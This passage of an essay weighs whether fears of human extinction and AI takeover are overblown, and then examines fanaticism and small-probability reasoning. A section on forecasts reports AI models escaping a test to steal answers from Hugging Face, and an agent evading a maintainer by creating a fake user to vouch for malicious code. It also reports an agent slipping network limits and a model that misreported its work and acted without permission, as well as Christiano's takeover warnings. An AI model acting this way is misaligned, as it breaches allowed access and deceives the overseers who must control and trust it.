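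Near the end, Horgan concedes that people may sometimes need to discuss whether anyone should use a technology before they know whether it could work, because waiting might make it too late to restrain. He asks only that they base the ethical discussion on a realistic assessment of current research. This is sensible advice, but any assessment of where research is heading is a forecast, and a sceptical forecast can be wrong too. Waiting for proof that a technology works reduces the time wasted on fantasies, but it also leaves less time to prepare if the technology does arrive.

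### How criti-hype works

Lee Vinsel had a broader target in his February 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He took up Brock's phrase and introduced his own term, "criti-hype", for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's promotional claims. According to Places Journal's *Lee Vinsel*, he is an associate professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech and a co-founder of The Maintainers, a research network. He also co-wrote *The Innovation Delusion*, which argues that an obsession with new things has disrupted more important work.

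In Vinsel's account, people with something to sell first tell investors and journalists that their product will soon transform society. A critic then accepts this prediction but presents the promised benefits as risks. The critic thus repeats the claim that the product is enormously powerful, and may even make it more convincing by appearing to oppose the product.

The company gets free publicity, and the critic benefits as well. An alarming technology attracts readers and research money, and an academic known as an expert on its dangers gains prestige. These benefits depend on the technology seeming as powerful as its makers claim, so the critic has little incentive to check whether it works.

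The critic in this account may be completely sincere and may dislike the company intensely. Horgan's suspicion about Musk is different, because there the seller deliberately gives the warning himself. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a short introduction to a podcast about Vinsel's idea, conflates the two. It jokes about an AI that fires all the nuclear weapons or turns everyone into paperclips, and suggests that people say such things when "they're selling something". That could be true of the head of an AI company, but it poorly describes Bostrom or Beckstead, who were philosophers writing about extinction and had no AI system to sell. Philosophers do need grants and enjoy prestige, though, so Vinsel's version of the charge could still apply to them.

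Vinsel said that technology has risks, but he objected to critics who let promoters tell them what those risks are. A critic who has checked what a product does can conclude that it is dangerous without engaging in criti-hype.

In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) applies both Brock's and Vinsel's ideas to the regulation of AI in the United States. The paper is about "Impossible AI", meaning systems that are said to do something no AI could ever do. For example, the Israeli company Faception claims to judge from a picture of someone's face whether that person is a terrorist. A critic who warns that governments will use such software to expose everyone's secret intentions has accepted the company's main selling point. A critic who demands equal accuracy for people of every race has also come close to accepting it, because the demand suggests that the software could be accurate. Sharma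 recommends objecting first that the software cannot do the job at all.

A system that does not work can still hurt people. Software that cannot read emotions may keep an applicant from getting a job, or lead border guards to treat an honest traveller as a liar. Sharma describes how this argument influenced the European Union's AI Act. The first draft of the law would have required little more than telling people about emotion recognition and giving their data extra protection. Campaigners objected that these rules risked legitimizing a practice with almost no scientific basis. The final law banned emotion recognition at work and in education, with exceptions for investigating crime.

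Sharma's warning about criti-hype is aimed at people who campaign against AI systems already in use. Most of them worry about discrimination and policing, and have no interest in the far future. The charge can therefore apply to people who care about present harms as well as to people who care about future catastrophes, since either group can believe an advertisement too readily. Both groups can also wrongly dismiss a technology as bogus. Sharma admits that people disagree about which tasks are really impossible, and campaigners who make this mistake will not be ready when the technology works.

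### Starting from existing pain

Vinsel returned to the subject in an April 2024 essay advising academics who study technology. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University in Australia, describes the essay in *Start Where the Pain Is*, a post republished by the National Education Policy Center. Vinsel had noticed that many academics who speak out against injustice spend their careers studying technologies that, he joked, barely exist. They pick a new invention, then look for harms it might cause. Selwyn adds that studying a fashionable technology can quickly bring citations, book contracts and grants.

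Vinsel writes that anyone who claims to care about human suffering has "to study actual human suffering". He recommends that researchers begin with people who are already suffering, read what scholars of poverty or discrimination have learned about the causes, and only then ask what part technology plays. The causes he lists include a lack of safe housing, clean water, healthy food and medicine, along with stress that damages people's health.

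Brock's model is Julia Ticona's research on people in insecure work. Ticona found people in phone shops, petrol stations and convenience stores, rather than starting with the latest job apps, and gradually learned how they used their phones to get by. They led her to see that being connected tied them into an unequal system that profited from them. Researchers often assume instead that poor people suffer because they lack access to digital technology.

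Selwyn tests the advice on his own field. During the pandemic, education researchers wrote many attacks on software that watches students through their webcams during exams. Selwyn agrees that the software was awful where universities used it, but most universities never adopted it. He thinks students suffer far more from money troubles and from the clumsy platforms they have to use every day.

Selwyn also considers the reply that early criticism might stop a harmful product from spreading. If it did, the product would stay rare and the critics would seem to have worried about nothing. He doubts that the critics deserve the credit. In his view, many education companies never intend to build their products at scale and mainly want an exciting idea to show investors. He may be right, but either explanation would account for the low use of exam software. To tell them apart, someone would have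 to find out why universities turned the software down.

Vinsel's method is a reasonable correction for a field that chases new gadgets, but it is limited as a general rule for doing good because it can find only problems that already have victims. A donor who followed it would soon arrive at malaria and bednets, but would never work out what the asteroid telescope costs or how much risk it removes, because no one has ever died in an impact of that size.

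## Is human extinction a wishful worry?

Taken literally, Brock's phrase "wishful worries" does not fit human extinction, because nobody would like to have that problem. His bored centenarians have at least had extra decades of life, but extinction leaves nobody with anything. The phrase fits an asteroid impact worst of all, since one could happen without any new technology.

The phrase "wishful worry" comes closer to fitting when the danger comes from a technology, because people who fear the technology must assume that it will work extremely well. A machine able to overpower every government could presumably also cure many diseases, and some people who now fear such machines used to look forward to them. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he admitted he and his colleagues had always assumed it would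 be a good thing if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Someone who wants a premise to be true may accept it too easily, even if they dread what follows from it.

Longtermists also count some losses as existential that sound much more like Brock's examples. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covered any failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond the Earth. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that stayed on Earth and invented little would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Yet its citizens, unlike the victims of a holocaust, might reasonably call their failure to settle the galaxy a nice problem to have.

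Critics who apply the phrase to extinction anyway usually make one of three complaints: the technology will not work, the worry serves the people who sell it, or the worry draws attention and money away from actual agonies. Each complaint needs different evidence. Engineering results and old forecasts can help to show whether the technology is feasible. The second complaint needs evidence of who profits from the fear, and the third needs evidence that, for example, malaria charities have lost donations.

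*Robot Rights?* (Birhane and van Dijk, 2020) shows that doubting a technology will ever exist is a separate complaint from objecting to the time spent debating it. Birhane and van Dijk doubt that intelligent robots will ever exist, but they say it would not matter if they were wrong, because they think the debate over robot rights already harms disadvantaged people by drawing ethicists away from biased software and exploited workers. A critic can therefore grant that superintelligence is coming and still object to the time people spend on it. Arguing only that superintelligence is impossible doesn't address what else people would do with that time.

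### When "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the complaint about feasibility twelve years before Brock's essay. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a pattern of argument in discussions of human enhancement and nanotechnology. A sentence opens with "if" and a technology that might conceivably exist one day, then moves to a consequence that seems to need attention now. The "if" is then forgotten, and readers debate the consequence as though the technology were already on its way.

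One of his examples is the conquest of ageing. If scientists could make people immortal, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Once people treat that possibility as a fact, they regard anyone who doubts that the research will succeed soon as an accomplice to murder, even though immortality has become no more likely.

Extrapolation makes the slide easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let totally paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The devices managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. But "a similar rate" can mean very different things. Speech runs at very roughly 750 letters a minute. The devices would have matched it by about 2013 if their speed had kept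 growing twentyfold every four years, but would have needed more than six centuries if they had kept gaining 38 bits a minute every four years.

Nordmann thought that ethical concern was scarce and that his colleagues were wasting it on debates about machines that read minds. Meanwhile, doctors were already implanting electrodes that could change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and engineers were using radio tags to build "smart" surroundings that track what people do.

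Nordmann's targets included Bostrom, who had argued in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility that such machines will arrive within fifty years. Nordmann answered that failing to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously, and he compared the argument to creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He had a point about the form of the argument, since we cannot rule out an invasion from another galaxy either, and nobody prepares for one. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, which is a much weaker claim than the equal odds Nordmann read into it.

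Nordmann conceded that his criticism doesn't apply to some warnings about the future. With global warming, politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody called for an ethics of life under water. Warnings about asteroids and nuclear war also easily escape his criticism. Astronomers can see asteroids, and Nordmann himself cites Günther Anders, a philosopher who argued that atomic weapons had made it possible for humanity to destroy itself at any time.

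Nordmann's critique therefore applies to extinction only where the danger depends on something nobody has built. He also argues that we cannot judge radical enhancement because we cannot make sense of ourselves as radically enhanced beings. That argument does not apply even to these dangers, because everyone understands what it is to be dead.

### A rash and a runaway machine

Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied to Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists should choose their subjects by how much of value is at stake, rather than by how speculative the subjects are. What is at stake depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, so preparing for a bad enough outcome can be worthwhile even when it will probably never happen. She also thought that avoiding speculation altogether would leave scientists without ethical guidance as their work advanced.

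Suppose a new sunscreen contains tiny particles that have a 90% chance of giving a million people a mild rash. Suppose also that someone warns of a microscopic machine that could copy itself without limit and consume everything alive, though nobody knows how to build one. Nordmann would focus on the rash and treat the machine as a subject for fiction until somebody showed how to make it. He speaks well of ethicists who waited patiently for a genuine problem with nanotechnology, which turned out to be whether small particles are toxic.

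On Roache's approach, the answer depends on the odds. If the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, the expected loss is again 8,000 lives, which is surely worse than 900,000 mild rashes. At one in 100 billion, the expected loss is less than a tenth of a life, and the rash deserves more attention. So weighing severity does not always favour the more frightening scenario, at least for someone who counts only the living. For a longtermist who expects 10¹⁴ future people, the expected loss is a thousand lives even at one in 100 billion, so the machine again takes priority.

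Nordmann could reply that both probabilities are invented and that the choice between them determined the conclusion. That is a serious difficulty, but ignoring the machine amounts to giving it a probability of about zero, which is also a guess. The sensible first step is probably to pay a few chemists to find out whether anyone could build such a machine. Nordmann should have no objection, since he wants people to examine how credible a technological promise is before they debate its consequences, and Roache would get a better estimate. Astronomers resolved most of the uncertainty about large asteroids in much the same way, by looking for them.

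It is harder to say when ethicists should examine a technology, since waiting can make it too late to restrain it, as Horgan conceded. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, suggests matching the ethics to the technology's maturity. While a technology is young, ethicists would mostly study who is making promises about it and what those promises assume, then turn to its consequences as these become clearer. A stricter view, from an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, is that reasoning about idealized technologies can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations.

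That seems too strict for a danger that allows no second attempt. People can follow a practical recommendation such as "keep an eye on this field" without knowing what the finished device will look like. De Jong accepts that an improbable scenario may deserve serious attention if its effects could be vast. Some harms are also hard to undo by adjusting a technology later, and De Jong gives the example of a quantum computer powerful enough to break the codes that protect private data.

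### How the forecasts turned out

Enough time has passed to check some of the judgements that Nordmann, Horgan and Vinsel made about which technologies would arrive.

The sceptics' doubts about nanotechnology have held up well. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* recalls that investors put billions into it in the early 2000s, and that one of them promised the most important breakthrough of the century. The boom ended in a bust. Some of the people Nordmann criticized wanted society to prepare for global abundance once factories could assemble goods molecule by molecule, but that preparation has brought little benefit so far.

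The record on brain implants is more mixed. They had not reached the speed of speech by 2020, so Nordmann was right to doubt the minutes. But in 2023 a team at Stanford University reported an implant that let a woman who had lost intelligible speech communicate at 62 words a minute, about 40% of the speed of ordinary conversation. That year British and American regulators also approved the first treatment based on CRISPR, for sickle cell disease.

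Horgan was too pessimistic about both technologies if he meant that they would stay in the laboratory. But he was mainly objecting to fears about enhancement, and he still looks right about those, since the technologies have so far arrived without the harms people feared. The implant decodes words that a patient is trying to say, which is far from letting a tyrant read minds, and treating a blood disease has not split humanity into Lee Silver's two species.

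Sceptics have done much worse on AI. In early 2021, less than two years before the release of ChatGPT, Vinsel thought enthusiasm for AI was already fading. Talk of an "AI winter", the industry's name for a collapse of interest and investment, returned in October 2025, when Fortune (2025) described corporate projects stuck in trials and growing doubt that revenues would ever justify the spending. Fortune left open whether one would come.

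Nordmann's word "incredible" no longer suits the prospect of AI that matches people at everything. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that by November 2026 AI systems could do acceptable work on about 40% of a set of freelance jobs that each take a person some ten hours, up from under 2% a year earlier. AI also produced a surge of results in mathematics that October, and BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports one researcher's view that it surpassed the previous decade. AI systems still fail at most of the freelance jobs, so they have not yet matched people at everything, but thirty of Bostrom's fifty years remain.

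The researcher was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. At a lecture in Toronto that month, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field reports. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military.

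Christiano has no quantitative model behind the word "high" and says any number would be a subjective opinion. He would expect roughly even odds if companies built AI as fast as they could, but he does not think they will, so he hopes for much better. In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. That makes him more worried than most of the AI researchers in the survey Greaves and MacAskill cite, whose median answer was 5%, though the questions differ.

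Christiano's forecasts have also changed quickly. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel (2023) called his timelines relatively modest, with a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Three years later, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slowed down. The two forecasts may not refer to quite the same level of ability. Thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have drawn much the same picture in 2016. A sceptic could say that he settled on the idea first and has looked for evidence since, but one would expect the same consistency if he had been right about where AI was heading and wrong about how fast.

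The takeover has not happened, but some smaller harms have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, to get the test's answers, as Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026) recounts. Field reports Christiano's account of another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent set up a second agent to pose as a user and vouch for the code.

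These cases count against one of Grba's arguments. He saw no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would think of domination by itself and make it its ultimate purpose. The models that broke into Hugging Face did not need that idea. They were trying to get test answers, and another company's security was blocking them. Stealing answers is still far from overpowering an army. Christiano and Wiblin say the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the exceptions they give are large: the models did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over.

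Christiano's warning passes only half of the test that Nordmann drew from global warming. The cheating and the rapid gains in ability are happening now, so researchers can study them without assuming a breakthrough. A takeover within three years is still an "if", because it probably also requires AI to speed up AI research until the systems outclass people at almost everything, and then to use that advantage against human institutions. But the probability is not minuscule on Christiano's figures. A 15% chance of losing control within three years is more than two billion times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century, though losing control would not necessarily kill everyone.

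Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years without destroying itself. That is only partly reassuring, because nobody would have been around to record an extinction. For the same reason, a longer track record will not settle whether human extinction is a wishful worry.

### Who gains from the fear?

Grba also makes a strong version of the charge about motives. In his account, money from the technology industry helped build up the study of existential risk. Institutes close to the companies then spread the idea that AI may become almost all-powerful, which suits businesses that depend on large promises. This account could be true even if nobody is lying, so it is harder to dismiss than Horgan's suspicion about Musk. Grba concedes that some people in the field criticize its main ideas.

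People who work on safety have interests too. Infobae reports that after Christiano's lecture, the technology site Gizmodo pointed out that some safety organizations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only this motive. Rob Wiblin, who introduces the published lectures, begs listeners to act and recommends that anyone who can work on the problem full-time do so.

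But some of the people who have made the most money from AI deny the danger. Jensen Huang used to run Nvidia, which makes the chips many AI companies depend on. Hinton puts the chance that AI will escape human control and wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. In September 2026, Huang dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Huang denies the risk and Musk asserts it, though both have a financial interest in AI, so having such an interest can't be enough to make a person wrong.

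A motive matters because it affects how much we can learn from what someone says. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that the strongest AI models are seriously hard to control. If a company would warn about this whether or not it were true, because the warning attracts investors, then its warning tells you nothing. You should stay at 5%, and you have no reason to drop to zero. Now suppose the company does something expensive, which it would do 30% of the time if its models were hard to control and 10% of the time if they were not. Your estimate should rise to about 14%. (The numbers are only for illustration, but the difference between cheap and expensive evidence is real.)

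In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its researchers found in safety tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. But it was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, so OpenAI was giving up something that customers would have paid for. The news came out a day before the company's annual developer conference, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

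Days earlier, OpenAI had also suspended training, testing and other work in which its most powerful models used tools, until it had better precautions. It did so after an agent that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped.

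Waiting lost OpenAI time and sales but not its whole investment, because it kept the model underlying Astra and plans to go on refining it. It also had an ordinary commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want an assistant that misreports its own work. Publicity seems an unlikely motive. OpenAI's head of safety systems said only that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar, not that it was too dangerous to release, and OpenAI admitted that the new product follows instructions less reliably than the old one. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers found a real fault, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because a model can lie about its work without being able to kill anyone.

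Statements from company heads deserve less weight. Earlier the same month, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. CNA reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, and so did Musk. Horgan might again attribute Musk's endorsement to marketing. Company heads give up little by calling for a slowdown before anyone has slowed down, and a general slowdown might even protect the companies that are already ahead.

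People outside the companies would have to rely less on anyone's motives if they could check the evidence themselves, but much of it is private. Infobae reports that Christiano complained in his lectures that three researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had spent weeks at Anthropic going through internal data. They reached a conclusion similar to his about how fast progress might accelerate, but they could not publish the results. A donor can judge asteroid risk more easily, because anyone with a good enough telescope can check the orbits and no company has a product that depends on the answer.

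## Should a tiny chance of an enormous good beat a near-certain benefit?

A billion dollars' worth of bednets would save about 250,000 people. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending the same sum on AI safety research has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe as bad as extinction, so it is worth far more lives in expectation. But in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, the research makes no difference, and about 250,000 people die who could have been saved with bednets.

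Choosing the research at those odds is bold, but it doesn't make someone a fanatic in the philosophers' sense. A fanatic thinks that however small the chance, and however good the certain alternative, a large enough prize makes the gamble better. Someone could accept odds of one in 100,000 but refuse one in a trillion, whatever the prize.

Nick Bostrom's 2009 dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" shows that a fanatic would have to give his wallet to a mugger who promised a large enough reward, however unlikely the mugger was to deliver it. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The mugger then offers a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. That is worth a thousand days in expectation, which is surely more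 than the wallet is worth. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can promise more days.

Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability falls as fast as the reward grows. This is a good reply to a mugger, who has a motive to lie. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, replaces the mugger with a physics project. A donor with $2,000 can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Even if the research has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives, it has the higher expected value. This conflicts with Wilkinson's own intuition, but he concludes that the research is the better option.

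### The devil's tickets

Expected value theory leads to fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of an enormous good over a near-certain benefit, whenever there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Many philosophers treat this as a reason to reject the theory. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem arises even without expected value theory.

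In one thought experiment, God gives someone on their deathbed a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 99.9%.

| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
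| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life for practically nothing and will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first reckless, which is nearly the same as being a fanatic. A timid person refuses at some point, however many years the devil offers in return for that thousandth of the probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

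The same argument works for any good that can grow without limit, including the number of people saved. Unless we are timid, a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a small enough drop in its probability. Repeating this trade a finite number of times can bring the probability as close to zero as we like, and by transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original certainty.

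Giving up transitivity leaves a person open to repeated losses. If someone accepts every swap but prefers the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge a small fee to swap them back and then start again. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour giving up transitivity, though they concede that the paradox is a fair reason to take the option more seriously.

They argue that timidity is harder to defend than its common-sense appeal suggests. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. In a new version, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people, but there is a 1% chance that the machinery fails and the ticket saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next version saves 100,000 people, or 998 if the machinery fails. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the machinery fails. A timid person who would not accept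 the drop from 10% to 9.9% for any number of lives has to reject one of the steps. They must then hold that losing one life in an unlikely breakdown matters more than saving ten times as many people in an outcome that is 99 times as likely.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson first tries to weaken the intuition against fanaticism by arguing that people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. This is a good reason to distrust a feeling that one in a million is the same as zero, but a weaker reason to think that 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ should count for something.

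He then argues that the ranking of two options should not change if we multiply everything at stake by the same amount. If saving one person for certain is better than a 40% chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain is better than a 40% chance of saving 2,000. Suppose someone would not give up the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize, however large. If they would give up the certainty of saving one person for the same chance of a large enough prize, they break this rule, because they refuse the same gamble when everything at stake is a thousand times bigger.

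If no prize would tempt them to accept even a mild headache, they keep to the rule. But then, somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where no prize at the lower one, however large, beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The first seems much easier to accept, since many people think it is reasonable to be more cautious when more is at stake. Wilkinson would answer that the thousandth life is worth as much as the first. But a person can agree and still be cautious about risking all thousand.

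His last argument assumes that what matters is the total value of the world, including the lives of everyone in the past, such as the people of the Bronze Age Indus Valley, about whom historians know little. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of an immense good. The donor is so unsure about the past that the world's total could be billions of lives higher or lower. Saving 1,000 people lifts the total to a given level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by 1,000 lives or fewer. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the chance of that is less than one in a million. If the prize is also large enough, the gamble has the better chance of reaching every level, and even on very cautious theories of choice, such an option is better.

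So the donor should gamble. But suppose the donor could first spend years studying the Indus Valley and find out exactly how well its people lived. Whatever the answer, a donor who rejects fanaticism would then see no reason to prefer the gamble. They already know what they would think after the research, and yet they have to think the opposite now. (The argument needs uncertainty with very long tails, so a donor who is more confident about the past could escape it.)

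Fanatics have a very similar problem, which weakens the argument considerably. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two lives saved if heads comes up on the first toss, four if it first comes up on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, but every actual result is finite, so an expected value maximizer would swap any result for a new game. Given two separate games, they know they will prefer the second to whatever the first pays, although the two are equally good beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a version of this problem, unless it gives up the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

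Fanaticism also creates a problem for longtermists' own calculations. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life beats a certain ordinary one, the same chance of living for ever must beat it too. Any chance of an infinite good then outweighs every finite good, and the estimate of 10²⁴ future people hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas think the practical advice might stay much the same, because a flourishing civilization is probably best placed to find an infinite good if one exists. But the reasons would be strange, since the main point of preventing climate change would be to keep that search going. If our descendants became almost sure that the search was hopeless, they would still have to spend nearly everything on it, even if they could build a utopia instead.

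Staying neutral may not be easy either. Some philosophers treat uncertainty between moral theories like any other uncertainty and weigh each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on standard assumptions, anyone who does this and gives any credence to a reckless theory must act recklessly. This is at least as good an argument against handling moral uncertainty that way as it is for recklessness.

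### Ignoring the smallest chances

The simplest way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton points out that people who always maximize expected utility can end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. He also argues that we live only once, so we cannot count on long shots paying off on average. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns what everyone does together, and that over enough choices even fanatical gambles will pay off. This reply works for moderately long odds, but not when the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Even if eight billion people each took a gamble every second for a billion years, they would take only about 10²⁶ gambles, which is far too few.

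The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends discounting very small chances. He argues that people have limited time and cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so any workable rule must allow a margin of error and may treat a chance close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that the rule about what to ignore would need its own margin of error. If we may ignore one chance in a million, we may also ignore two in a million, then three, and eventually any chance at all.

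*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) uses a game to illustrate a more basic difficulty. Suppose we ignore anything less likely than one in 10,000, and someone offers to pay us a random whole number of dollars between −1 and 99,998. The game is obviously worth playing, since it pays about $50,000 on average and we can lose at most a dollar. But each of the 100,000 possible results has a probability of one in 100,000, so under this rule we would ignore them all.

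Beckstead and Thomas suggest repairing the rule by ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, except to break ties. This gives the right answer in Pruss's game and still lets us refuse the mugger. But it makes the exact threshold enormously important. Creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still recommends some terrible long shots if their odds are slightly above the threshold.

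Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues for ignoring some small chances on the more modest ground that our evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability. Nobody can tell whether the mugger's chance is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁵, a difference that changes the expected value by a factor of ten billion. This seems right about muggers, though coarse evidence does not show that zero is the best estimate. The argument also doesn't apply when the odds are well known, as in a fair lottery with a quadrillion tickets.

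### A ceiling on value

We could instead hold that there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If no future could be worth more than 100 trillion ordinary happy lives, then a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of anything is worth at most a tenth of a life, whatever the mugger promises. A limit also explains why someone might refuse one of the devil's swaps. If a ticket is already almost as good as any ticket could be, multiplying the years by ten adds very little.

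However, the distance to the ceiling depends on facts unrelated to the choice. If distant galaxies have been full of happy creatures for billions of years, the universe's value may already be close to the ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then do almost no good, which is very hard to believe. Wilkinson makes the same objection using the example of ancient Egypt, arguing that a donor should not need an Egyptologist to decide between two charities today.

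A ceiling also doesn't rule out all strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too. Its citizens can either give everyone alive a modest benefit if the historians are right, or give a few people a similar benefit if a far-fetched conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. With a ceiling, the second option may be better, because only a terrible past would leave much room for improvement. A matching floor under bad outcomes seems even worse, since it implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, more of it barely matters.

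### Aversion to risk

Most people would reject the mugger's offer simply because it is too risky. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the other she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it still seems reasonable for her to choose the 49.

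The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows this. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and lets a cautious person give the bad ones more weight than their probabilities alone would. A simple version raises the probability of getting a given outcome or a better one to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, Sheila's 50% chance counts as 0.5¹·⁵, or about 35%, so the gamble is worth only about 35 species to her.

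Caution of this kind does not defeat the mugger. Raising a one-in-a-quadrillion chance to the power of 1.5 gives it a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²³, which is still above zero, so the mugger only has to promise more. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the theory avoids recklessness only if value also has a ceiling, or if we change the theory so that it practically ignores the smallest chances.

Pettigrew worries about what caution does to longtermism. He supposes there is a one in 100,000 chance of a future with a billion happy years, a one in ten million chance of a future with a billion miserable years, and a 1% chance of extinction within a century. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to mediocre or shorter futures. A donation can lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which makes all the other futures, including the miserable one, slightly more likely in proportion. In expected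 value, the donation is worth about a billion years of wonderful life.

For a cautious person, represented by a power of 1.5, the weight of the best future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight of the worst rises from one in ten million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future counts for nearly five times as much as the happy one, despite being a hundred times less likely. By this weighting, preventing extinction makes things worse on balance, and a charity that worked for a painless end to humanity would be better than doing nothing. Pettigrew does not endorse such a charity, and he leaves open whether we should accept the conclusion or take it as proof that something is wrong with the longtermists' view of what is good.

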